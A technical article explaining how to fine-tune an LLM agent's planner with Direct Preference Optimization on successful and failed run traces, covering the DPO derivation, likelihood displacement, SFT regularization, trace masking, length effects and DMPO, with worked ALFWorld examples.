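# Fine-tuning an LLM planner with Direct Preference Optimization on successful and failed agent runs

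## Planners, executors and the records of agent runs

An LLM agent uses a large language model (LLM) to work on a task over many steps, calling tools or acting in an environment and reading the result before it acts again. Many agent systems divide this work between a planner, the language model that writes the steps of the task, and an executor, the model or program that carries them out by clicking, typing, running code or moving about. Most systems store a record of each run, called a trace or trajectory, which includes whether the task succeeded. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of outputs, one better and one worse, by raising the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. A developer can look for such pairs in stored traces of successful and failed runs and use them to try to improve the planner.

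*PLAN-AND-ACT* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the division between planner and executor with a web agent that must follow the top contributor to a GitHub project. The planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor reads the page's HTML and turns the first step into a click on a particular link. The top contributor's name isn't available for the first plan, so in the full design the planner writes a new plan after every action. A static planner writes one plan for the whole run, while a dynamic planner keeps rewriting it. Each trace has only one outcome, but with a dynamic planner it may contain a dozen plans.

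### Explicit and implicit plans

Both static and dynamic plans are explicit text, separate from the actions, but a model can also plan while it acts. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompts a single model to mix written thoughts with actions and observations. Formally, it enlarges the agent's set of actions $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. A thought is an action from $L$ that changes only the text the model reads before its next step, not the environment. The model may use one thought to break the goal into parts and another to note progress or revise its approach after a useless search result, so the planning is spread across the run.

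Xiong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, call this implicit planning and set it against a system with a separate planner. In their notation, lightly adapted, the probability of a plan $p$ and a run $e$ for a task $u$ is

$$P(p, e \mid u) = \pi_g(p \mid u)\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid u, p, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})$$

where $\pi_g$ is the planner, $\pi_\theta$ the executor, and $a_t$ and $o_t$ are the actions and observations. The planner's whole contribution is the one factor in front, and training can work on that factor alone. A ReAct agent has no such factor, and its log has no separate text to compare with another plan.

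Explicit plans seem to help, but it is hard to say by how much. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) selected 158 tasks on simulated websites that five models without a planning module had failed in all 25 attempts. With a plan of some kind, agents solved 45 of them at least once. Zambrano and colleagues credit all 45 to planning, which is probably too generous, because agents made nearly 200 new attempts at each task across 39 combinations of model and plan format. The best combination solved about 11%.

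### What a trace contains

The two traces below are invented, with commands and replies that imitate the household text game in *ALFWorld* (2020), where an agent types commands to move around rooms and handle objects. The task is "look at the CD under the desk lamp". Xiong and colleagues also use this task, and the plan on the left closely follows theirs.

| | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
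| Plan | 1. Find the CD. 2. Take the CD. 3. Go to the desk lamp. 4. Switch on the lamp. | 1. Find the CD. 2. Go to the desk lamp. 3. Switch on the lamp. 4. Look at the CD. |
| Action 1 | Go to shelf 1. *Reply: a CD and a bowl are here.* | Go to shelf 1. *Reply: a CD and a bowl are here.* |
| Action 2 | Take the CD. *Reply: you pick up the CD.* | Go to desk 1. *Reply: a desk lamp and a pencil are here.* |
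| Action 3 | Go to desk 1. *Reply: a desk lamp and a pencil are here.* | Switch on the lamp. *Reply: the lamp is on.* |
| Action 4 | Switch on the lamp. *Reply: the lamp is on.* | Look at the CD. *Reply: nothing happens.* |
| After that | The game ends. | The executor repeats action 4 until it runs out of steps. |
| Outcome | Success | Failure |

The plan on the right fails because it has no step for picking up the CD. In ALFWorld, looking at an object under a lamp requires that the lamp is on, the agent is at the lamp, and the agent is holding the object. *NeSyPr* (2025) gives these conditions as a formal goal for the same task with a book. The failed run meets only the first two, although its plan reads well and ends with the words of the task. ALFWorld reports only success or failure, so a person or another system has to work out why the run failed.

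Real agents fail at this task in much the same way. *Improving Retrospective Language Agents via Joint Policy Gradient Optimization* (2025) includes a run with a bowl in place of the CD. The agent passes the bowl on one desk, searches drawers and shelves, switches on the lamp and then tries to look at the bowl, but never picks it up in the printed steps. In a run from *STAPO* (2026) on the CD task itself, the agent takes the CD at step 21. It then examines the CD on the spot and goes to a desk and on toward a bed, without mentioning a lamp in its written reasoning for those steps. The task can also be completed in more than one order. In a successful run from *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025), the agent finds the lamp first, then fetches a bowl from another desk and carries it back.

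A run can fail even when its plan is good, because the executor may not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) used a rule-based checker to test whether an ordinary ReAct executor carried out the steps of a given plan in order, allowing extra actions in between. On three of the four benchmarks, it did so in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. (The abstract gives 22–45%, which leaves out the worst case.) Longer plans were followed much less often. On ALFWorld, one model followed about 50% of its plans with four or five steps, but only 5% of those with six or seven. Switching to executors built to enforce the plan's structure raised success on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, since the strongest executor design there tries several plans and keeps the best run. Even so, much of an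 agent's success rate depends on the executor, which training the planner does not change.

### Training on the successes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest way to use a good plan, trains a model to reproduce an example output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a task $u$ and a plan $p$, the loss is $-\log \pi(p \mid u)$, which falls as the model gives more probability to each next token of the plan. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and, for each large matrix it adapts, trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a LoRA pair of rank 16 has about 131,000 entries, or 0.8% as many. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in their survey of the field, *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, that LoRA updates under 1% of the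 weights and typically matches full fine-tuning in quality.

The training examples usually come from successful runs. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 traces with correct answers. Erdogan and colleagues needed plans as well as actions, so they used one model to filter out failed runs and another to write the plan implied by each remaining trace. Builders still select runs this way; *AREX-2* (2026), for example, keeps or drops whole traces, mainly based on their final scores. Failed attempts inside a kept trace stay in the context, but steps that made no progress receive no loss, so the model isn't trained to imitate them.

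A filter like this discards the right-hand column of the table. SFT on the left-hand plan raises the probability of that plan, and the loss doesn't include the right-hand one. Because the two plans open with the same step and share most of their words, the training may well make both more likely. The filter also discards the information that the right-hand plan doesn't work, even though it looks sensible and this planner is quite likely to write it.

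Some evidence suggests that the loss matters. *Trial and Error* (2024) argues that copying only expert successes gives an agent a sub-optimal policy. Its method instead trains the whole agent on contrasts between better and worse traces. When Xiong and colleagues compared this method with SFT on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it beat SFT on three of four test sets. On unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, it scored 74.1 to SFT's 57.0. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, it scored slightly lower than SFT, 77.1 to 79.3.

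Failed runs can be useful even for plain imitation. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model solved 16.1% of its test tasks after training on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 15.4% after training on 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6. Because the teachers differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of failure versus success, and training on 8,100 successful DeepSeek runs raised the score to 20.6%. An 8-billion-parameter model gained little from the failed runs, solving 3.5% of the tasks. Success and failure are also rough labels, because they apply to whole runs. *GeoDisaster* (2026) warns that a successful run can include violations that later actions corrected, and that a model imitating the run learns the violations too. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025)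 points out that failed expert runs contain useful actions that the usual filter discards.

### Why train only the planner

A builder could train the whole agent on these traces, but training only the planner takes less compute. The planner can be one small model, and its output is a few lines long, while a trace may contain dozens of thoughts, actions and replies. It also doesn't have to come from the same model family as the executor. In tests by Zambrano and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved about 9 of the 158 hard tasks when it followed its own step-by-step plans and about 17 when it followed plans written by GPT-4.1 mini, although the counts are so small that the gap could shrink if the tests were repeated.

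The larger advantage is that one trained planner can serve several executors. Xiong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama planner, first with SFT and then with DPO, and gave its plans to agents they had not retrained. GPT-4o's average score across ScienceWorld and ALFWorld rose from 69.6 to 79.4, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama's rose from 73.8 to 83.1. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach but replaces DPO with reinforcement learning (RL), which trains on a reward for each output. Its planner needed about 50 rounds of RL, compared with about 400 for a method that trains the executor. *Mastermind* (2026), a system for reproducing software vulnerabilities, also trains its planner and freezes its executors.

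The executor still limits how much a planner can help. Si and colleagues' planner raised the average score of a small Llama executor by 19.9 points and that of GPT-5, which needed less help, by 3.6. Xiong and colleagues found that plans made a 3-billion-parameter executor perform worse, apparently because it followed instructions too poorly to use them.

### Access to the weights

DPO changes a model's weights, so the builder must be able to train the planner's weights. The executor can be a model behind a paid interface that doesn't allow training. For a while, OpenAI offered DPO on its own models as a hosted service. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Direct preference optimization*, each example consists of a prompt, a preferred output and a non-preferred output, and each output must be a single final message. This format can hold a plan but not a multi-step trace. The guide also recommends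 running SFT on some of the preferred outputs before DPO.

OpenAI is now winding the service down. On May 7, 2026, it closed the service to organizations that had never run fine-tuning, and on July 2 to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, no customer will be able to start a new job. OpenAI is also retiring the base models that the guide lists for DPO, which are GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The shutdown date for nano in OpenAI's *Deprecations* was October 23, 2026, and OpenAI will retire the other two on January 14, 2027, along with every fine-tuned version of them. A planner trained there in early December 2026 would be usable for less than six weeks.

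That leaves models with openly published weights. Companies still sell hosted training for these. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* covers Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, though it advertises only SFT and RL. A builder can also run DPO with free software on rented or owned hardware, as Xiong and colleagues did on eight A100 GPUs without LoRA.

### Three questions

To train a planner on recorded runs, the builder first has to decide which plan was better. The left-hand plan in the table succeeded once, possibly by luck, and running each plan several times would give a more reliable comparison. The builder then has to find a plan to pair it with. Logs seldom contain two plans for the same task in the same room, and a log with no failures has no plan to reject. After training, it can be unclear what the planner has learned. A planner that starts writing "take the CD" may now handle any task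 that requires moving one object to another, or it may only be more likely to write the word "take".

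## The DPO loss applied to plans

DPO trains on a task and two plans for it, one chosen and one rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the loss for people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. The derivation doesn't require the outputs to be chat replies, so the loss applies unchanged to the two plans for looking at the CD.

### From a reward to a loss

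Suppose every plan $p$ for a task $u$ has a reward $r(u,p)$, such as the share of runs that would succeed with it. A planner $\pi$ that simply maximizes this reward may drift into strange text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the planner as it stood after SFT:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi}\big[r(u,p)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

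The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over plans sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models give every plan the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(p \mid u) = \frac{1}{Z(u)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid u)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(u,p)}{\beta}\right)$$

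The normalizing term $Z(u)$ is the sum of the rest of the expression over every possible plan, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Rewriting the objective as $\beta \log Z(u) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ confirms the solution, because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The ideal planner thus reweights the reference model's plans. If one plan always succeeds and another never does, the reweighting multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

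Nobody can compute $Z(u)$, because it runs over every text the planner could write. DPO gets around this by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(u,p) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(p \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid u)} + \beta \log Z(u)$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It puts the probability that plan $p_w$ beats plan $p_l$ at $\sigma\big(r(u,p_w) - r(u,p_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(u)$, so subtraction removes it. Putting the planner in training in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for one pair:

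$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(p_w \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p_w \mid u)} - \log \frac{\pi(p_l \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p_l \mid u)}\right]$$

The quantity $m$ is the margin. Computing it requires four log-probabilities, one for each plan under each of the two models, but no separate reward model.

The Bradley–Terry model can fit run outcomes exactly, although it was a modeling assumption for human preferences. Suppose the executor runs each plan once, independently, and the developer keeps the pair only if one run succeeds and the other fails. If the plans succeed with probabilities $q_w$ and $q_l$, the odds that the success belongs to $p_w$ are $q_w(1-q_l)$ to $q_l(1-q_w)$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, as the reward. If the plans succeed 80% and 50% of the time, the better plan is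 labeled the winner in four of every five kept pairs on average, and the labels are reversed in the fifth.

### Beta and the weight on each pair

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which for one pair is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(p_w \mid u) - \nabla \log \pi(p_l \mid u)\big]$$

The bracket gives equal weight to raising the chosen plan's log-probability and lowering the rejected plan's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the update according to the margin. It is 0.5 at the start, rises toward 1 if the planner shifts toward the rejected plan, and shrinks toward 0 as the margin grows, so a pair that is easy to separate soon contributes little. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this factor and found that it could cause the model to degenerate.

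In the loss, $\beta$ multiplies the difference between the two log-ratios to give the margin. A margin of 1.8 requires a difference of 18 at $\beta = 0.1$, 180 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 3.6 at $\beta = 0.5$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the planner move much further from the reference model before the gradient becomes small. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 0.1 in *PGPO*, which trains an agent to write a pseudocode plan before it acts.

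With enough noisy labels, the margin would eventually stop growing. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises an output's probability as long as its true win rate exceeds the rate the model implies. For the plans that work 80% and 50% of the time, the margin would settle at $\log 4$, or about 1.39. But a log usually contains a given pair only once, with one label. The observed win rate is then 100%, which no finite margin can match, so the loss on that pair can always fall further. The final margin therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

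### One pair in numbers

The log-probabilities below are invented, with $\beta = 0.1$. Both possible endings give the same loss.

| | Start | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen plan, log-probability | −40 | −42 | −38 |
| Rejected plan, log-probability | −45 | −65 | −61 |
| Change in the chosen plan | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Change in the rejected plan | 0 | −20 | −16 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
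| Loss | 0.693 | 0.153 | 0.153 |

At the start of training, the planner is identical to its reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. The planner already gives the chosen plan 148 times the probability of the rejected one, but this does not lower the loss because DPO measures change from the reference model.

In ending A, the margin is $0.1 \times (-2 + 20) = 1.8$ and the loss has fallen by more than three quarters. The weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.14, so further training on it will change little. Yet the planner is now about seven times less likely to write the chosen plan than before. Ending B has the same margin, but the chosen plan is about seven times *more* likely. A developer can't distinguish the two endings from the loss or the share of pairs with a positive margin. The log-probability of the chosen plans shows the difference, and recording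 it requires no extra computation.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call ending A likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the chosen outputs falls along with the preference loss. Since probabilities sum to one, other outputs must become more likely. They call the displacement benign if those outputs are about as good as the chosen output and catastrophic if they are much worse. For a planner, shifting probability from "take the CD" to "pick up the CD" does no harm, but shifting it to "put down the CD" does.

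Their explanation starts with how a language model picks a token. The model condenses the text so far into a vector, the hidden state, and scores each next token by the inner product of that state with the token's own vector. The two CD plans both open with "1. Find the CD. 2." and then differ, one continuing with "Take" and the other with "Go". The shared opening adds the same amount to both log-ratios and cancels from the margin, so the DPO loss doesn't constrain the opening's probability. Where the plans diverge, a training step moves the hidden state along the difference $W_{\text{Take}} - W_{\text{Go}}$ between the two token vectors. This also raises the score of every other token whose vector points in that direction, and some may gain more than "Take". When the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do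 with the meaning of either word.

This happens even when a model trains on a single prompt. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to favor the answer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In a larger test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own replies. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favor another.

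Similar pairs are therefore the risky ones, but similarity has to be measured in the model's hidden states. Razin and colleagues sum the hidden states over the chosen output, $H_w$, and over the rejected output, $H_l$, and compute the score $\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$. They trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. Training on high-scoring sets lowered the chosen outputs' log-probability, and training on low-scoring sets raised it. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect. This matters for plans because they often differ by one step. The overlap between the two CD plans is a reason to check their score, but it doesn't show how training on them will change the chosen plan's log-probability.

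Displacement also occurs outside the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both chosen and rejected outputs lost probability on held-out test data. It is less clear where that probability goes. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO lowers the probability of nearly every output and shifts it to the one that was already most likely, excluding the rejected output. A planner would then fall back on its usual plan, which may not be the chosen one.

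DPO can raise the probability of chosen outputs, although the same work reports an argument that it must lower it. The argument is that the average log-ratio against the reference model is a negative KL divergence and so can't be positive. But this identity holds for outputs sampled from the reference model, with chosen and rejected ones averaged together, so the chosen outputs can rise if the rejected ones fall enough. Ending B is consistent with the identity, with changes of +2 and −16, and in Razin and colleagues' tests, training on low-scoring pairs raised the probability of their chosen outputs.

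### Adding an SFT term

The usual remedy is to add the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen plan:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi(p_w \mid u)$$

In the table, this term would be larger in ending A than in ending B, so the two endings would no longer tie. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) describes SLiC-HF, a method from the same period as DPO whose loss already combined a ranking term with a term for imitating good outputs.

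The best evidence for the SFT term in agent training comes from Cao, Wang and colleagues, whose preference pairs contain a plan and the run that followed it. When they removed the term from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 agent, its scores fell by 7.1 points on familiar ALFWorld tasks, 8.2 on unfamiliar ones, 7.4 on WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and 8.0 on TextCraft (a crafting game). No other part of the method mattered as much. Without the term, the agent still beat plain SFT on all four tests, but by only 1.5 points on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, and it had pseudocode plans that the plain SFT agent lacked.

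However, *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that a $\lambda$ large enough to eliminate displacement also lets the SFT loss dominate the update and increases the risk of overfitting. Training is then mostly imitation, and the rejected plan has little effect. *LookAlike* (2025), which trains models to write plausible wrong answers for math quizzes, warns that the two losses can conflict. It alternates between SFT and DPO instead, and reports more consistent output than with the combined loss.

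A value of $\lambda$ is hard to carry over from one project to another. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five values from 0.01 to 0.5, and 0.03 gave the best score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark. It reports that at 0.5 the SFT term roughly matched the DPO loss at the start of training. That implies an SFT loss of about 1.4, which is plausible as a per-token average but far too small for a sum over a whole reply.

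When an SFT term is added to the DPO loss, the relative strength of the two terms depends on whether the software sums or averages the SFT loss over tokens. For a 40-token plan with $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.05 with respect to the chosen plan's log-probability at the start of training, and 0.014 once the margin reaches 1.8. With $\lambda = 1$ and a sum over tokens, the SFT gradient has a constant magnitude of 1, which is 20 times the DPO gradient even at the start. Averaging reduces the SFT gradient to 0.025, so the DPO term is stronger early in training and the SFT term becomes stronger as the margin grows.

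*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a narrower penalty that avoids some of this. It subtracts $\max\big(0, \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p_w \mid u)}{\pi(p_w \mid u)}\big)$ within the margin. The penalty applies only when the chosen plan has fallen below its starting probability, so it would penalize ending A but not ending B.

The alternative is to remove the pairs with high similarity scores, which cause the problem. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores led to more refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more than that caused refusals to fall again. Filtering this heavily suits a large dataset. A developer with 300 pairs of plans would keep only 15 to 45, so it is more practical to add a modest SFT term and monitor the chosen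 plans' log-probability.

### Whole traces: masking and length

So far the output has been a single plan, but many agent builders apply DPO to whole traces, which mix the model's own text with replies from tools and environments. The probability of a trace is the product of $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ for each action and $P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$ for each reply, where the state $s_t$ is everything before step $t$. The reply probabilities are the same whichever model acts, so they cancel when the trained model's probability for the trace is divided by the reference model's. The log-ratio of a trace is therefore a sum over the model's own tokens only.

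Training software that receives the trace as one long text must mask the game's replies, that is, leave their tokens out of the sum. In the failed CD run, the executor repeats "look at the CD" and the game keeps replying that nothing happens. Without a mask, DPO would train the model to give that reply a lower probability, even though the reply is correct and the model never has to write it.

In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to solve math problems with a Python interpreter. They trained over several rounds, with and without the interpreter's messages in the loss. Masking those messages raised the average score on two math benchmarks by 1.2 to 2.4 points, though the unmasked versions still beat SFT. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same mask in both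 the SFT and DPO losses for agents that look up financial data.

Masking doesn't remove the effect of length. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so tiny changes per token can add up to a large change over a long output. Suppose a chosen trace has 200 tokens of the model's own text, the rejected one has 600 because the failed run kept repeating steps, and every token in both loses 0.03 of log-probability, about 3% of its probability. The log-ratios are −6 and −18, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 1.2, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.263, even though the model has learned nothing about which actions work. Failed runs are often the long ones, so the model can use this shortcut in much agent data. Length also contributes to displacement. Razin and colleagues noticed that in the pairs with high similarity scores, the rejected output was often the longer one.

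Dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens removes the shortcut, since both traces in the example would then score −0.03. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) combines this with a term that keeps probability on the outputs. On seven general benchmarks, ordinary DPO lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by 2.8 points, while the combined method lowered it by 1.0. Because the method makes both changes at once, the improvement can't be attributed to the length correction alone.

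Failed runs can also be too short. In Cao, Li and colleagues' tests, 43.9% of the 32-billion-parameter SFT model's traces ended without an answer, and DPO used that model's own inferior traces as the rejected examples. After DPO, 5.8% of traces ended without an answer, and average answer quality rose from 1.93 to 2.71 on a five-point scale. In the 8-billion-parameter version, DPO increased the number of tool calls per question from 5.8 to 7.0. The share of traces that ran out of context before answering rose from 10.2% to 16.3%, and average answer quality fell from 2.52 to 2.35. Training on contrasting traces also affects how long the model continues, even if the developer didn't intend it.

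### The normalizing term across many states

The original derivation worked because both outputs shared one $Z(u)$. In a trace, the model makes a decision in every state, and each state has its own normalizing term $Z(s_t)$. After two traces diverge, they pass through different states, so their normalizing terms no longer match.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues work out what remains. Write $V(s_t) = \beta \log Z(s_t)$ for the value of a state, meaning how well the best model can expect to do from there after paying the penalty. For that best model, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of each action equals the expected value of the next state minus the value of the present one, with the final reward taking the place of the next state's value at the last step. Adding up the steps of a trace with final reward $R$ gives

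$$R = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big]\Big)$$

The first sum is what DPO computes. $V(s_1)$ is the same for two traces with the same starting point and cancels, as before. The last sum is luck: how much better or worse each reply turned out than the action gave reason to expect. If the tools are deterministic, so that the same action after the same history always brings the same reply, the luck is zero and ordinary DPO on masked traces is exactly right. (The loss as Xiong, Shi and colleagues print it has the chosen and rejected traces swapped, and a developer who copied it literally would train the model backward.)

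When an agent deals with a live website, a search engine or a human customer, the same plan can succeed in one run and fail in another. DPO trains the model to prefer the plan from the successful run, even if it succeeded only by luck. This is less of a problem with a Python interpreter or a text game restarted from the same saved position, because both are close to deterministic.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) trains a planner on whole traces and treats each trace as one large output. This leaves only one normalizing term, which depends on the question and cancels. But the ideal distribution in that derivation reweights complete traces, including the replies inside them, and a planner can't change how often a given action gets a lucky reply. The simplification is sound under the same condition, that replies are deterministic. The paper also points out a practical weakness, that every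 action in a trace receives the same signal whatever it contributed.

### DMPO and its assumptions

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the objective so that there is only one normalizing term from the start. Their method, DMPO, replaces the penalty on the model's choices in each state with a penalty on its occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$. This is the share of its time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The solution has the familiar form

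$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

with a single $Z$ for all states and actions. Each step of a trace now contributes the same constant, $\beta \log Z$, but a trace of thirty steps still collects more of these constants than a trace of ten. DMPO therefore divides each trace's discounted reward by the sum of its discounts, $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$ for $T$ steps. Each side is left with exactly one $\beta \log Z$, and the two cancel. The result looks like DPO with a weight $\phi(t,T)$ on the log-ratio of each action, larger for early steps than for late ones.

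The weight that Shi, Yuan and colleagues print is $(1-\gamma^{T-t})/(1-\gamma^T)$, counting steps from $t = 0$. It doesn't agree with their own derivation, which leads to $(\gamma^t-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma^T)$. One of their corollaries exposes the gap. It states that for $\gamma = 0$ only the first step counts, but the printed formula then gives every step a weight of 1. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the two versions differ widely:

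| | Derived weight | Printed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Step 2 of 4 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Step 3 of 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Step 4 of 4 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Total for 4 steps | 1.73 | 3.27 |
| Total for 20 steps | 2.00 | 19.00 |

With the derived weight, a 20-step trace counts for hardly more than a 4-step trace, which mostly removes the length shortcut. The printed weight leaves the shortcut in place. A small $\gamma$ also discounts late steps under the derived weight but gives them *more* weight under the printed one. Shi, Yuan and colleagues found that a small $\gamma$ worked best when the failed traces were full of repetition, and their explanation, that it discounts the late steps, is true only of the derived weight. Anyone who implements DMPO should therefore start from the derivation.

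A deeper problem is that the solution can require an occupancy no agent can achieve. A language agent's state contains its whole history, so the agent can't reach a late state more often without also passing through the earlier states more often. But in a task like ALFWorld's, where the reward is 1 at the end for success and 0 everywhere else, the formula for $d^{\pi^*}$ multiplies the final successful steps by $e^{1/\beta}$ and shrinks all the earlier ones by $1/Z$. Shi, Yuan and colleagues concede that the ideal occupancy may be out of reach, but they call DMPO a good approximation and say it is exact in many cases. Those cases don't include rewards that arrive only at the end, which are what most logs record.

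Dividing by length also ranks traces by their average reward per step, so a success in ten steps outranks one in thirty. Developers often want this ranking, but it results from the need to cancel $Z$ and is not based on evidence about preferences.

The measured gains are small. With noisy failures as the rejected traces, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons across two 7-billion-parameter models, by 0.005 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. It lost on familiar ALFWorld tasks with both models, once by 0.041, the largest difference of the ten. With the noisy failures filtered out, DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks against 0.685 for the method from *Trial and Error*, which uses ordinary DPO, but the two were within 0.01 of each other elsewhere. DMPO also has $\gamma$ to tune, which DPO lacks. DMPO's most convincing result is that its performance held steady as the noisy failures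 got longer, while DPO's dropped quickly. Shi, Yuan and colleagues tested this by sorting the failures into three groups by length.

### The one-shot plan

A planner that writes one plan before the run begins avoids most of these difficulties. The prompt is the task and perhaps an initial observation of the room, and the output is a few lines of the planner's own text with no tool replies in between, so only the prompt needs masking. Both plans share the same $Z(u)$, so the original derivation applies without DMPO or any assumption about tools. This holds even if the environment is random, because a plan's reward can be defined as an average over all possible outcomes of executing it. Bad luck in one run then makes the label less reliable but doesn't change the form of the loss.

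Length also matters less. If a rejected plan is 20 tokens longer than the chosen one, the same uniform drop of 0.03 per token adds only 0.06 to the margin, compared with 1.2 for the two traces. Displacement remains a problem because it requires only that the two outputs be similar, and plans for the same task usually are.

The exact cancellation requires identical prompts. If the planner sees a list of the furniture, two runs of "look at the CD under the desk lamp" in different rooms have different prompts. Pairing their plans leaves $\beta \log Z(u_1) - \beta \log Z(u_2)$ in the margin, which nobody can compute. For a dynamic planner, the prompt also includes the run so far, so two of its plans make a clean one-shot pair if they follow the same history. If a developer pairs the dozen plans from one run with the dozen from another, the executor's actions and the environment's responses come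 between the plans, and the luck term returns.

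## Judging a plan by the outcome of its runs

A trace records how one run ended, but DPO needs to know which of two plans is better. A plan's quality can be defined as the average outcome a particular executor would get with it over many runs. For a task $u$, a plan $p$ and an executor $E$,

$$Q_E(u,p) = \mathbb{E}\,[R \mid u, p, E]$$

where $R$ is the outcome of a run: 1 for success, 0 for failure, or a fraction if the environment gives partial credit. The average covers everything that varies between runs, including the executor's random choices and the replies of websites and tools.

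The outcome of a single run can be misleading for both good and bad plans. The failing CD plan has no step for picking up the CD, but an executor may pick it up anyway, and the bad plan is then logged as a success. An executor may also skip "take the CD" in the good plan and fail.

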